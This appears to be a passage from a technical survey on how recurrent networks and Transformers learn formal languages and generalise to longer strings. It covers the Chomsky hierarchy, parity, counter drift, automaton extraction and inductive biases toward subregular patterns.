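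This seems to conflict with the perfect parity scores of Delétang and colleagues. van der Poel and colleagues suggest that short training strings may be important. A one-symbol string makes that symbol's effect on the answer obvious, whereas a string of 20 symbols gives only their combined effect. Delétang and colleagues included strings of every length from 1 to 40 and also reported the best of ten runs rather than an average.

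### Infinite strings

An experiment on infinite strings also found that large automata are not always hard to learn. Engineers use such strings to describe systems that should never stop, such as a lift controller. A typical requirement is that whenever a happens, b must eventually follow. An infinite string has no end at which an automaton could accept or reject it, so a Büchi automaton accepts a string if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. The sets of strings that Büchi automata recognise are called omega-regular languages.

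Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025), in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, used only infinite strings that eventually repeat, because these can be encoded as finite strings. Each has a beginning u followed by a loop v that repeats forever, and is written u$v. For example, b$ab stands for bababab and so on. The encoded strings of an omega-regular language form an ordinary regular language. Its finite automaton may need many more states than the original language's Büchi automaton, because it reads the loop only once and has to keep track of where the loop would lead from each Büchi state.

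They trained one plain RNN for each of 27 requirements for lifts, traffic lights and similar systems. Training strings had up to 64 symbols. On strings of 65 to 512 symbols, 23 networks scored above 99.9% and two more averaged 99.8%. The Büchi automata had between 3 and 105 states, and accuracy showed no significant correlation with their size, but with so many scores near 100%, there was little variation for size to explain. The networks' weights did grow with the number of states.

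The remaining two networks scored 81.5% and 76.8%. Both were perfect until the strings reached about 300 symbols or more, and then did no better than guessing. A test that stopped at 250 symbols would have missed the problem. In both cases, the Büchi automaton has an accepting state that it can never leave, so the network has to remember for the rest of the string that the automaton reached that state. Pert and colleagues suggest that this memory fades, but they have not tested the explanation, and they trained only one network per task.

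### What makes a probabilistic automaton hard to learn?

In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) looked for a property that might predict a language's difficulty better than the number of states in its automaton. They generated 2,100 random deterministic probabilistic automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols, drew 20,000 strings from each, and trained about 15,000 LSTMs and 15,000 Transformers as language models.

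Their measure of failure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the automaton's distribution p and the network's distribution q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over all strings y. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the network assigns too little probability to strings that the automaton often produces. It measures how well the network fits the whole distribution, so it barely measures the fit on strings much longer than those the automaton usually generates.

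The best predictor for LSTMs was the automaton's rank. Each state has a list of scores, one per symbol, which the softmax function turns into next-symbol probabilities. The rank is the smallest number of these lists whose weighted sums can produce all the others. If three states have the scores (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), the rank is 2, because the third list is the sum of the first two. An automaton with many states can still have a low rank.

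Rank matters because a neural language model uses the same output matrix for every state. With D hidden units, every list of scores it produces is a weighted sum of that matrix's D columns. Borenstein and colleagues prove that the network can therefore match the automaton exactly only if it has at least as many hidden units as the automaton's rank.

They then estimated how much the divergence changes when each property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

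| Property | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Average length of the strings | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Number of symbols | +0.22 (not significant) | +2.10 |
| Entropy (how random the strings are) | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Hidden units in the network | −0.63 | −2.76 |

The number of states had a small effect on both architectures after accounting for rank. Transformers did much worse on longer strings and better on more random ones, perhaps because more random strings contain less structure to learn. The average divergence was lower for LSTMs (8.72) than for Transformers (13.5), although the researchers lacked the resources to tune the Transformers separately for each language.

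Such estimates can mislead if the properties affect one another. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automaton with two branches, one producing strings of a's and the other producing strings with an odd number of b's, a version of parity. If the automaton rarely takes the parity branch, a network may do badly on parity because it has seen few examples. But the strings in the two branches also differ in average length, so changing how often the automaton takes each branch also changes the lengths in the training data.

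To separate these effects, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built a sampler that fixes how often a chosen event, such as a particular symbol or a visit to a particular state, occurs in the training data without changing the automaton. For each state, the sampler first computes the probability that the rest of the string will contain the event exactly 0, 1, 2 or more times. It then generates each string one step at a time, weighting every step by the probability of still reaching the required number. Generating ordinary datasets and keeping only those with the right number would take far too long, because such datasets quickly become rare as the number moves away from its usual value.

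The researchers generated 952 automata, each with 50 states and 10 symbols, and compared ordinary sampling with their own method, which directly sets how many times a symbol occurs. With ordinary sampling, networks seemed to get worse at predicting a symbol as its number of occurrences rose to about 250, and better after that. With the researchers' method, more occurrences led to better predictions. The misleading trend arose because automata that naturally produce few examples of a symbol tend to be easier to learn.

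The same method confirmed that parity is harder for Transformers than for LSTMs, regardless of the number of examples. As examples of the parity branch increased, the Transformer's divergence levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the Transformer's.

These findings cast doubt on the exact figures in the table of properties above, especially those for string length and entropy, which nobody set directly. The figure for rank is more reliable, because Borenstein and colleagues built up to eight versions of each automaton with the same transitions but different ranks, and their proof gives a reason to expect the effect. But changing the rank also changes the probabilities, and therefore the string lengths. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues did not test rank, and they trained each architecture at only one size.

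### Prompts that break a rule

An input can also differ from the training data by breaking a rule that every training string obeyed. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) treats a language as a combination of two rules. For aⁿbⁿ, the rules are that the numbers of a's and b's are equal and that all a's come before all b's. A network trained only on such strings has to continue bbaab. This string already breaks the order rule, but the network can still make the numbers equal by adding one a. The researchers call this rule extrapolation.

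They trained language models on six languages and measured how often the completed string obeyed the rule it could still satisfy. The table shows averages over five training runs. "Random" is a model that gives every next symbol the same probability, and xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM.

| Language | Level | Random | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Regular | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
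| b's, then an even number of a's | Regular | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| aⁿbⁿ | Context-free | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested | Context-free | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Context-sensitive | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Two kinds of bracket, may cross | Context-sensitive | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the LSTM and Mamba are better for regular languages and the Transformer is better for languages higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. The scores broadly support this, although the xLSTM had a higher average score than Mamba on both regular languages, and the LSTM matched the Transformer on crossing brackets.

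But the level of the language is probably not the reason. Both regular languages test parity, because they require an even number of a's. The Transformer had not learned either language, since even on prompts that broke no rule it produced an even number of a's only 39% and 16% of the time. A regular language without modular counting might have given a different ranking.

The LSTM's results are also easier to understand in terms of counters than levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. If brackets of different kinds may cross, as in ([)], a network needs only one counter for each kind. The test prompts begin with a closing round bracket, which breaks the rule for round brackets, but the counter for square brackets can still work normally. With aⁿbⁿ, there is only one counter, and a prompt such as bbaab starts with two b's, so the count falls below zero, which never happens in training. This may be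 why the LSTM kept the numbers of a's and b's equal in only 38% of cases.

A string that has already broken a rule also has no strictly correct continuation. A network that then follows neither rule fits the training data just as well as one that keeps following the unbroken one. The scores therefore measure how the network tends to continue such strings rather than whether it has learned the language.

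### How well does the hierarchy predict the results?

The hierarchy works well as an upper limit on the languages on which recurrent networks generalise. In the two studies that covered several levels, plain RNNs met the standard for success only on regular languages and tasks. LSTMs succeeded beyond the regular level only on bucket sort and majority, which need only counters. A ranking by type of memory, with counters as a separate type, would have predicted these results better than the hierarchy's four levels do.

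Below that limit, a language's place in the hierarchy poorly predicts how easily a network learns it. The hierarchy doesn't explain why parity, a two-state language, is harder to learn than many languages with dozens of states, or why automata of high rank are difficult for LSTMs. How easily a network learns a language depends on the memory the language requires, the training strings and how the network computes.

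The hierarchy is a poor predictor of how Transformers generalise because they do not update a state step by step, as the machines it ranks do. Without extra information about positions, a Transformer that sees the whole input at once could not tell one order of the symbols from another. Delétang and colleagues found that Transformers succeeded on only two of their 15 tasks, bucket sort and even pairs, which are at opposite ends of the range of the hierarchy they tested. The order of the input is irrelevant in bucket sort, and only the first and last symbols matter in even pairs.

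Order can't be the whole explanation, because it is irrelevant to parity too. Butoi and colleagues point to sensitivity, meaning how often a change to one symbol changes the answer. Changing any symbol changes the answer in parity, while in even pairs only a change to the first or last symbol does. Transformers tend to do badly on sensitive languages and well on insensitive ones, and the regular languages include both kinds.

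Transformers have a further problem with longer strings, because the numbers that encode positions beyond the training length take values that did not occur in training. Delétang and colleagues compared the activity in a Transformer's first layer at different lengths. The activity at 50 symbols was similar to that at 40, the longest training length, but at 150 it was completely different. They tried five ways of encoding positions, including two designed for longer inputs, and none let the Transformer reverse long strings. Recurrent networks avoid this problem because they apply the same update at every position.

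Delétang and colleagues suggest that more data and larger Transformers may never overcome these limits. But the Transformers in their main experiment had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the results don't show that the same limits apply to language models that can write them out.

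## How does training on short strings produce an automaton?

In the best-studied case, a recurrent network first memorises its training strings and then merges the memorised states until they form a finite automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe observed this in a network that learned parity (*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, 2025). The network had one layer of 100 ReLU units and small random starting weights. They trained it on every binary string of up to 10 symbols, about 2,000 in all, with no penalty to encourage simple solutions. It then gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

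### From a tree to an automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network after each pass through the training data. They treated the network's hidden vector after reading a string as a state, and merged two states if their vectors were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors. The transition for a symbol goes from a string's state to the state for that string with the symbol added.

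At first the automaton's outputs were arbitrary, and it had few states because small weights send all strings to nearly the same vector. It then gained states until it was a complete tree with a separate branch for every training string, like the tree in Merrill's example of a bad inductive bias.

States began to merge around the time the training error reached zero. If two strings produce the same hidden vector, they will still do so after the same symbols are added to both, because the update depends only on the old vector and the new symbol. If the strings have different lengths, as 01100 and 011011 do, merging their states can create a loop in the automaton, which allows it to read strings of any length. Once every transition led to an existing state, the network's error fell at all test lengths at the same time.

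### When do two states merge?

Mergers happen because nearby hidden vectors produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings should give the same output, but the network's output is correct for the first and wrong for the second. Moving the second string's hidden vector towards the first's also moves its output towards the correct one, so gradient descent can reduce the error by bringing the vectors together.

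Van Rossem and Saxe turn this into a simplified model of two nearby vectors. N is the number of continuations, the strings that can follow both in the training data. The model has three other quantities:

- d² is the squared distance between the vectors at the start.
- r is the average squared difference between the network's outputs for the two strings, divided by d².
- t is the average squared difference between the correct outputs.

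If c is a constant that depends on how fast the vectors and outputs change in training, the final squared distance is

A/2 + √(A²/4 + cNt), where A = d² − cNr

The vectors merge only if t is zero and A is negative. For example, with c = 1, d² = 0.04 and r = 0.01:

| Continuations | Correct outputs | A | Final squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always the same | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | Always the same | −0.06 | 0 |
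| 10 | Differ by 1 after one continuation | −0.06 | 0.97 |

If even one continuation has different correct outputs for two strings, their states stay apart. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and in every pair the two strings required the same output after every possible continuation.

Training can remove an unwanted difference between outputs either by moving the vectors together or by making the outputs less sensitive to the distance between them. More continuations help because each one then accounts for a smaller share of each training update, so more of the change comes from moving the vectors.

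The starting weights matter too. If each step of the untrained network shrinks distances by a factor G below 1, the vectors of long strings start very close together. For strings that always require the same outputs, the condition for merging becomes roughly

N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C

where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation and C is an unknown constant. Long strings should therefore merge more easily than short ones, and in the experiment mergers occurred only above a certain length.

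This condition also predicts a threshold. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the starting weights. Every network fitted its training strings, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the starting weights were small enough. Delétang and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained networks with a stack to reverse strings. Networks trained on strings of fewer than 10 symbols failed on longer ones, probably because they had memorised the training strings.

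The simplified model predicts that vectors which should merge approach each other steadily, so it doesn't explain why the tree forms first. A second version lets the two vectors move at different speeds, so one can pull away from the other before they meet. This is more likely when the strings differ greatly in length, because the network applies its weights more times to a longer string, so a change in the weights moves that string's vector further. In the experiment, the vectors of such pairs did separate more often before merging.

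### Does a finite automaton have to be the right one?

Van Rossem and Saxe argue that a network which has become a finite automaton must be correct at every length if its training data was sufficient. They say the data is sufficient if it includes all strings up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs, which is two for parity.

This guarantee is too strong. The counter that stops at 40, described earlier, is a finite automaton that labels every string of up to 40 symbols correctly but mislabels a string of 41 1s. The string length needed also depends on the learned automaton. By a standard theorem, automata with p and q states are equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to p + q − 2 symbols.

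Van Rossem and Saxe found better evidence that this network learned parity. They reduced the extracted automaton with Hopcroft's algorithm, which merges all states that give the same output for every continuation of the input, and obtained the two-state automaton for parity.

Similar behaviour appeared with tanh units and on tasks generated from random automata with up to seven states. However, the networks and tasks were small, and the theory covers only pairs of nearby vectors. In a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the hidden states did not merge in this way, but the attention patterns did.

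### Reading an automaton out of a network

In many trained networks, the hidden vectors for one state are loosely clustered rather than nearly identical. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual way to extract an automaton from such a network. Researchers collect hidden vectors from many strings, group them into clusters and treat each cluster as a state. If the same symbol leads from one cluster to several others, they keep the most frequent transition.

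Choosing how finely to divide the space is difficult. Too few clusters combine states that should be separate, and too many give an enormous automaton. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tested a method that splits the range of every hidden value in two. For their smallest networks, this gave 2⁵⁰ regions. The extracted automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

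Their own method queries the network instead. It uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which asks two kinds of question: whether a given string is in the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network answers the first kind. L* records the answers in a table of prefixes and suffixes, much like a Hankel matrix. For parity it might contain:

| Prefix | No suffix | Suffix 1 |
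|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accept | Reject |
| 0 | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Accept |
| 10 | Reject | Accept |
| 11 | Accept | Reject |

The table has only two different rows, so L* proposes an automaton with two states. Two prefixes share a state if adding any suffix tried so far gives the same answer for both. Hidden vectors can merge in training under the same condition.

The second kind of question is harder because a network can't be compared directly with an automaton. Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton from a rough division of the hidden space, which begins as a single region. When the two automata disagree about a string, the researchers run the network on it. The network's output either gives L* a counterexample or shows that a region needs splitting. The process ends when the automata agree or time runs out, but agreement doesn't prove that the automata match the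 network.

The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each network trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that researchers often use as tests. It also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds the method still hadn't found a small automaton that matched the network, so a perfect test score doesn't imply that a network contains one.

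### Extra states and missing states

A network can have more states than its task needs. Parity needs only two states, but Delétang and colleagues found four clusters when they plotted the hidden vectors of a network that had learned it. Each cluster corresponded to one combination of the result so far and the last symbol read.

They suggest that the network was also tracking whether the number of 0s was even, but doing so would not sort the vectors by their last symbol. A simpler explanation is that the update adds a different vector for each symbol, so the hidden state still reflects the last one. The four clusters match the four units in Minsky's construction for parity.

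Extra states are harmless if they lead to the same outputs. The network that van Rossem and Saxe studied kept far more than two states because many vectors that could have merged did not. Perhaps they never came close enough during training.

Networks can also seem to have too few states. In *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), Michalenko, Shah and colleagues trained networks on about 500 random regular languages whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. They trained classifiers to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden vector. Accuracy was not very high and fell as the automata grew. Non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

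Accuracy improved when they combined some of the automaton's states into "superstates", at each step merging the two states that helped the classifier most. Having fewer states to choose from always makes prediction easier, but these mergers improved accuracy more than random ones did. A few were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merger combined two states that both read a run of the letters a to d, but in different parts of the address.

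Superstates differ from the mergers in the parity network. In the smallest automaton for a language, any two states require different answers after some continuation, so a network that has really combined two of them must get some strings wrong. It might accept an address with a part missing, as the LSTM that accepted "25.net" did. Alternatively, the network may keep the states apart in a way that the classifiers could not detect. Either explanation could be right, because Michalenko and colleagues required their networks to reach a certain accuracy, not to be perfect.

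### Why small errors can add up

Even a network with the right states can fail on long strings if its transitions are slightly inaccurate. Suppose a hidden value is off by e, and the next step multiplies this error by λ and adds a new error δ:

new error = λe + δ

If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, the error never exceeds 0.02. If λ is 1 instead, the error reaches 1 after 100 steps. A state attracts nearby vectors when each step shrinks their distance from it, as happens when λ is 0.5. A tanh unit does this if its input is far from zero, where the curve is almost flat. Noise during training can make a network more likely to form such states.

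An extracted automaton can hide this problem because two almost equal vectors count as one state, even if the gap between them would grow with every further symbol. Tests on long strings are therefore still necessary. The parity network's correct answers at 10,000 symbols are good evidence that its errors did not build up.

### Why counters drift

Counters are more vulnerable to this problem than finite automata. To recognise aⁿbⁿ, a network must distinguish a count of 100 from a count of 101 however many symbols follow. Its update therefore can't shrink the difference between them, and an LSTM cell that preserves this difference also preserves any error in the count. Merging states can't reduce the task to a few states either, because aⁿbⁿ is not regular.

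Tests on short strings can miss the drift. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) trained ten LSTMs on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. Nine were perfect and the other made one mistake, which seemed to show that LSTMs can count without limit. But in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks also trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generally failed on strings of 1,000 symbols.

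LSTMs often fail in ways that look like slightly inaccurate counting. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, gave a trained LSTM the string a¹⁰⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰⁰. Some of its hidden units still counted up and down, but it predicted the end of the string after 997 b's. A 0.3% difference between the upward and downward steps would be enough to cause this.

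When Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 50, it worked until n = 100 and then began accepting strings with one b too many. Above n = 120 it rejected the correct strings. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* that the number format does not explain these errors, because the counts are far below the limit of the 32-bit numbers that such networks normally use.

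The scoring rule can also hide the problem. Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs on 100 strings from aⁿbⁿ, with n up to about 20. The LSTMs passed on the next 10,000 strings when they had to predict 99.5% of the predictable symbols correctly, but failed when they had to predict all of them. A network that always predicts another b after the first one makes only one mistake per string, at the end, so it passes the 99.5% test on long strings.

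The training loss is a poor indicator of drift. Ten LSTMs that Suzgun and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ reached similar losses but made their first errors at different string lengths. The 2022 study found that validation loss predicts performance on long strings, but that training for longer is not a practical way to lower that loss enough. These findings are compatible, since a drift of 0.3% changes a count of 50 by only 0.15 and may barely affect the loss.

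The loss function may be part of the problem. Lan and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ReLU networks by El-Naggar and colleagues, which found that the weights for exact counting are not an optimum of the standard loss functions. If so, even a training method that minimised such a loss perfectly would not produce an exact counter.

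## Which languages do recurrent networks favour by default?

When several rules fit the training data, recurrent networks tend to learn ones that depend on nearby symbols or on a memory that rarely changes. This preference often depends on how a network computes rather than on the class of the language, and networks with the same expressive power can have opposite preferences. Networks can appear to favour simple formal languages because many of the rules they tend to learn are low in the Chomsky hierarchy.

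### Three languages with equally small automata

The sound patterns of human languages seem to be subregular, and some linguists think people find such patterns simpler to learn. In 2013 Jeffrey Heinz and William Idsardi objected that a subregular language and a more complex regular language can have automata of the same size. Torres and Futrell (2023), in *Simpler neural networks prefer subregular languages*, tested whether LSTMs can tell such languages apart by simplicity. One of their test sets is Heinz and Idsardi's own example, three languages over the letters a, b and c:

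- No c comes directly after an a. This language is strictly local.
- No c comes anywhere after an a. This language is strictly piecewise, meaning that it forbids certain sequences of symbols even if other symbols come between them.
- No c comes after an odd number of a's. This language involves parity and is not star-free.

An automaton for any of them needs two states, "c allowed" and "c forbidden", plus one for rejected strings. It starts in "c allowed" and moves to "c forbidden" when it reads an a. The automata differ only in what they do next:

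| Rule | In "c forbidden", reads a | In "c forbidden", reads b |
|---|---|---|
| No c directly after an a | Stays | Returns to "c allowed" |
| No c anywhere after an a | Stays | Stays |
| No c after an odd number of a's | Returns to "c allowed" | Stays |

The number of states therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

### Counting the weights an LSTM needs

Torres and Futrell measured simplicity by the number of non-zero weights in a trained LSTM. They added a penalty to the training loss:

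loss + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

Gradient descent can't directly reduce the number of nonzero weights, because that number changes in jumps. The researchers instead multiplied each weight by a random mask that can be exactly 0, and trained the probability that each mask is 0. They penalised the expected number of weights that remain, so a larger penalty coefficient λ gives a sparser network.

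For each language, 2,000 words were sampled from a probabilistic automaton, and five-unit LSTMs were trained on them with penalties of various strengths. Each network's error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence per symbol, was plotted against its number of weights. A smaller area under this curve means that small networks can fit the language well.

In all three test sets, the area was significantly larger for the language that was not subregular. Torres and Futrell also compared the sizes of the networks whose error was below 0.01 bits. This table shows how many more weights the non-subregular language took:

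| What the non-subregular language counts | Compared with strictly local | Compared with strictly piecewise |
|---|---|---|
| a's, modulo 2 | 1 (not significant) | 6 |
| a's and b's, each modulo 2 | 24 | 23 |
| a's, modulo 3 | 45 | 44 |

In the first row, Heinz and Idsardi's example, the parity language took only about one more weight than the strictly local one. The evidence is much stronger in the other two sets.

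The difference is likely because an LSTM can follow the two subregular rules with gates that depend only on the current symbol. An *a* writes to the memory cell, and a *b* either erases it or leaves it unchanged. Under the parity rule, the effect of an *a* depends on what the cell already holds, so the network also needs weights from its hidden state to its gates.

All three non-subregular languages require counting modulo 2 or 3, which was also the hardest requirement for networks in the MLRegTest benchmark. The results are therefore good evidence of a bias against modular counting, but they don't show that LSTMs prefer languages in the order of the subregular classes. The MLRegTest results didn't follow that order either.

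Torres and Futrell also compared two subregular languages. The first is a toy version of vowel harmony, a pattern in many human languages in which the vowels of a word must match in some respect. Its words begin and end with b or c and can't contain both, though a's may come in between, as in bab or cacacac. The second has "first-last harmony", in which only the first and last letters must match, as in bcabcb. No known human language has this pattern. LSTMs became less accurate with fewer than about 40 weights on ordinary harmony and fewer than about 75 on first-last harmony.

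With these three letters, the smallest automata for the two languages have the same number of states. The distance over which the network must retain information may matter more than the number of states. In ordinary harmony, every b or c shows which letter the word must end with, but in first-last harmony only the first letter does.

### What small networks learn from ambiguous data

A language that takes few weights is not necessarily the one a network will learn from ambiguous data. To test this, Torres and Futrell trained LSTMs on about 1,600 words that obeyed both a local rule (no c directly after an a) and a parity rule. They then tested the networks on new words from each language and calculated

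preference = error on the parity language − error on the local language

Networks of almost every size were closer to the local language. This preference grew as the penalty made the networks sparser and was strongest at roughly 25 to 75 weights. The very smallest networks learned nothing and gave every symbol the same probability.

However, the training words obeyed both rules, so a network that fitted them perfectly would have learned both. A network shows a preference for the local language if it has learned the local rule but not the parity rule. The experiment therefore shows which rule a network fails to learn when it has few weights. Larger networks may have shown a weaker preference because they had also learned part of the parity rule.

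Torres and Futrell explain the bias in unpenalised networks with the "lottery ticket" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, training succeeds when a network's random starting weights happen to include a small subnetwork that already suits the task. If a language needs fewer weights, more subnetworks should suit it by chance. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Distance can affect how well recurrent networks learn even strictly local and strictly piecewise languages, which are both among the simplest subregular classes. In *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*, Avcu, Shibata and Heinz (2017) trained LSTMs and Elman networks on three languages of each kind. The LSTMs generally did worse on the strictly piecewise languages, where a forbidden pattern can span any distance. On the most complex of these, the Elman networks outperformed the LSTMs, although LSTMs are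 supposed to be better at remembering over long distances.

A shortage of data does not explain the LSTMs' difficulty. Avcu and colleagues gave the same data to RPNI, an algorithm that infers automata from examples. Its results suggest that the data was sufficient in almost all the strictly piecewise experiments but only a third of the strictly local ones.

### Sound patterns that people also prefer

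Networks sometimes favour the same sound patterns as people. In *Modelling a subregular bias in phonological learning with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Prickett (2021) simulated a 2008 experiment by Finley and Badecker in which participants learned how made-up words change so that their vowels match. For example, "kupoki" becomes "kupoku". This change fits both a rule that the vowels match the first vowel and a rule that they match the majority.

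The participants then chose what "kupeki" becomes. The first-vowel rule gives "kupoku" and the majority rule gives "kipeki". They followed the majority rule in only about 20% of trials. No known human language has a majority rule, and a finite automaton cannot compute it for words of unlimited length because it requires comparing two counts.

Prickett used a sequence-to-sequence network built from GRUs, in which one recurrent network reads the word and another writes the result. Attention gave the second network access to the first one's intermediate states. After training on the eight vowel patterns from the experiment, the networks also favoured the first-vowel rule.

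Prickett suggests that this may be because GRUs can't count. But every word had three vowels, so the majority rule didn't require unbounded counting. When Prickett added words that fitted only one of the rules, the networks learned either rule about equally well.

A simpler explanation is that the network learned only to copy the first vowel. In all eight training words, the first vowel stays the same and the third changes, whereas the majority-rule answers in the test change the first vowel and keep the third. Such a network would therefore seem to prefer the first-vowel rule.

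Prickett's second simulation concerned first-last harmony in the sounds s and sh. In a 2015 experiment by Regine Lai, people who heard words with this pattern behaved as if they had learned ordinary harmony. The networks did the same. Given two words, they favoured one in which all the s and sh sounds matched. If neither word met this condition, they chose at chance, even when only one had matching first and last sounds.

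Prickett attributes this to a bias towards local patterns, since recurrent networks have limited memory for carrying information across a word. The test is weak evidence for such a bias, because the words had just four consonants once Prickett removed the vowels. Prickett also measured the networks' preference by how likely they were to copy each word correctly, and words with only one kind of s sound may be easier to copy.

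The simulations support Prickett's main conclusion that a model can reproduce these human choices without a built-in restriction to subregular patterns. Prickett also cites studies in which some context-sensitive patterns were easier for both people and networks than similar context-free ones, the opposite of what a preference for lower levels of the Chomsky hierarchy would predict.

### Does a weaker architecture favour simpler patterns?

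Recurrent networks also learn sound patterns that people dislike or that no known language has, possibly because the networks are too expressive. Li and Zhou tested this idea in *Linguistics Vanguard* by comparing recurrent networks with less expressive convolutional networks on string-recognition tasks. An architecture's expressive power did not predict which kinds of strings it recognised well. Li and Zhou suggest that the convolutional networks succeeded because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in a string.

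Li and Zhou (2025) describe such a network in *CNNs that robustly compute vowel harmony do not explicitly represent phonological tiers*. Its first layer applies the same small detectors to every group of three neighbouring symbols, and three more layers combine the results. The network keeps only the highest value of each final detector across the string, and a classifier uses these values to accept or reject the string.

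The network learned a toy language in which a word's vowels must either all have umlauts or all lack them. Li and Zhou trained it on words of 2 to 4 syllables, and it remained almost perfect on words of 5 to 50. In principle, the network needs only two detectors, one for vowels with umlauts and one for vowels without, and can reject any word that activates both, however long it is.

Linguists often analyse vowel harmony by ignoring the consonants and comparing the vowels on a separate "tier". Li and Zhou found no layer that did this. The network represented vowels more strongly than consonants, but every layer still contained information about the consonants.

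Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *From Formal Language Theory to Statistical Learning*, prove that a linear classifier can recognise any language in the standard subregular classes if it receives the right features. For a strictly local language, these features could show which short substrings a string contains. How easily a network learns a subregular language may therefore depend on how easily it computes the features for that language. Convolutional networks, for example, are well suited to detecting short substrings.

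### How often the output changes

The clearest evidence that expressive power and bias are different comes from Ishii, Ueda and Miyao (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Inductive Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They generated 500 random binary strings of 100 symbols and labelled every prefix 0 or 1, with the label changing at most five times along each string. Networks were trained only on the labels immediately before and after each change, which gave them at most ten labels per string, and had to predict the rest.

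The researchers recorded a network's output after every symbol and used a Fourier transform to break this sequence into waves of different frequencies. They used the frequency of the strongest wave to measure how often the output changed. LSTMs and GRUs tended towards low frequencies and Elman networks towards high ones. None usually filled the gaps in the simplest way, which would be to repeat the last label until the next known change.

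GRUs and Elman networks have the same place in the hierarchy of saturated networks but had opposite biases. The GRU's gates may explain the difference, because they make it easy to keep a value unchanged. Adding layers to an LSTM also made its output change less often, even though it made the network larger.

These biases don't lead directly to success on formal languages. Butoi and colleagues found that LSTMs learned parity more reliably than plain recurrent networks, even though the correct output for parity changes at every 1, which might seem to suit Elman networks. The frequency experiment also used extremely sparse training data with random labels.

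### Forming questions in English

Chance can also affect which rule a network learns. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" A network could do this with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where English follows the hierarchical rule and moves "can".

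The training set contained 120,000 examples but no questions formed from sentences like this one, with a relative clause attached to the subject. McCoy and colleagues tested six architectures, training 100 networks of each on two versions of the language. They judged a network's choice by the first word of its question:

| Network | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | No clear preference | No clear preference |
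| GRU | Almost always linear | Mostly hierarchical |
| LSTM | Mostly linear | Mostly linear |

Results often varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For instance, most LSTMs with attention followed the linear rule, but one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. A few training runs could therefore give a misleading picture of an architecture's bias.

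All six architectures were also more likely to choose the hierarchical rule when the training data included subject-verb agreement. In this version of the language, the auxiliaries were forms of "do" that had to agree with their subjects, as in "the walrus does giggle". The agreement gives the network another clue to the structure of the sentence.

Even the GRUs with attention rarely formed the whole question correctly. They put the second auxiliary at the front and deleted it from its original place in only 3% of their outputs. In 24%, they put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted the first, a mistake that researchers have not observed in children.

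Both rules were also at the same level of the Chomsky hierarchy, because a finite automaton could in principle handle either one. A hierarchical rule can require a stack if clauses can nest without limit, but here no relative clause contained another, so each version of the language had a finite number of sentences.

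## Why should a bias toward simpler languages help on unseen inputs?

A preference for small automata can help on unseen inputs because there are few of them, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit a large set of training strings by luck. Also, two small automata that recognise different languages disagree on some short string, so short training strings can be enough to identify the whole language, including its longer strings. Both reasons depend on an automaton's size, not its level in the Chomsky hierarchy, and a regular language can need a much larger machine than a context-free language does.

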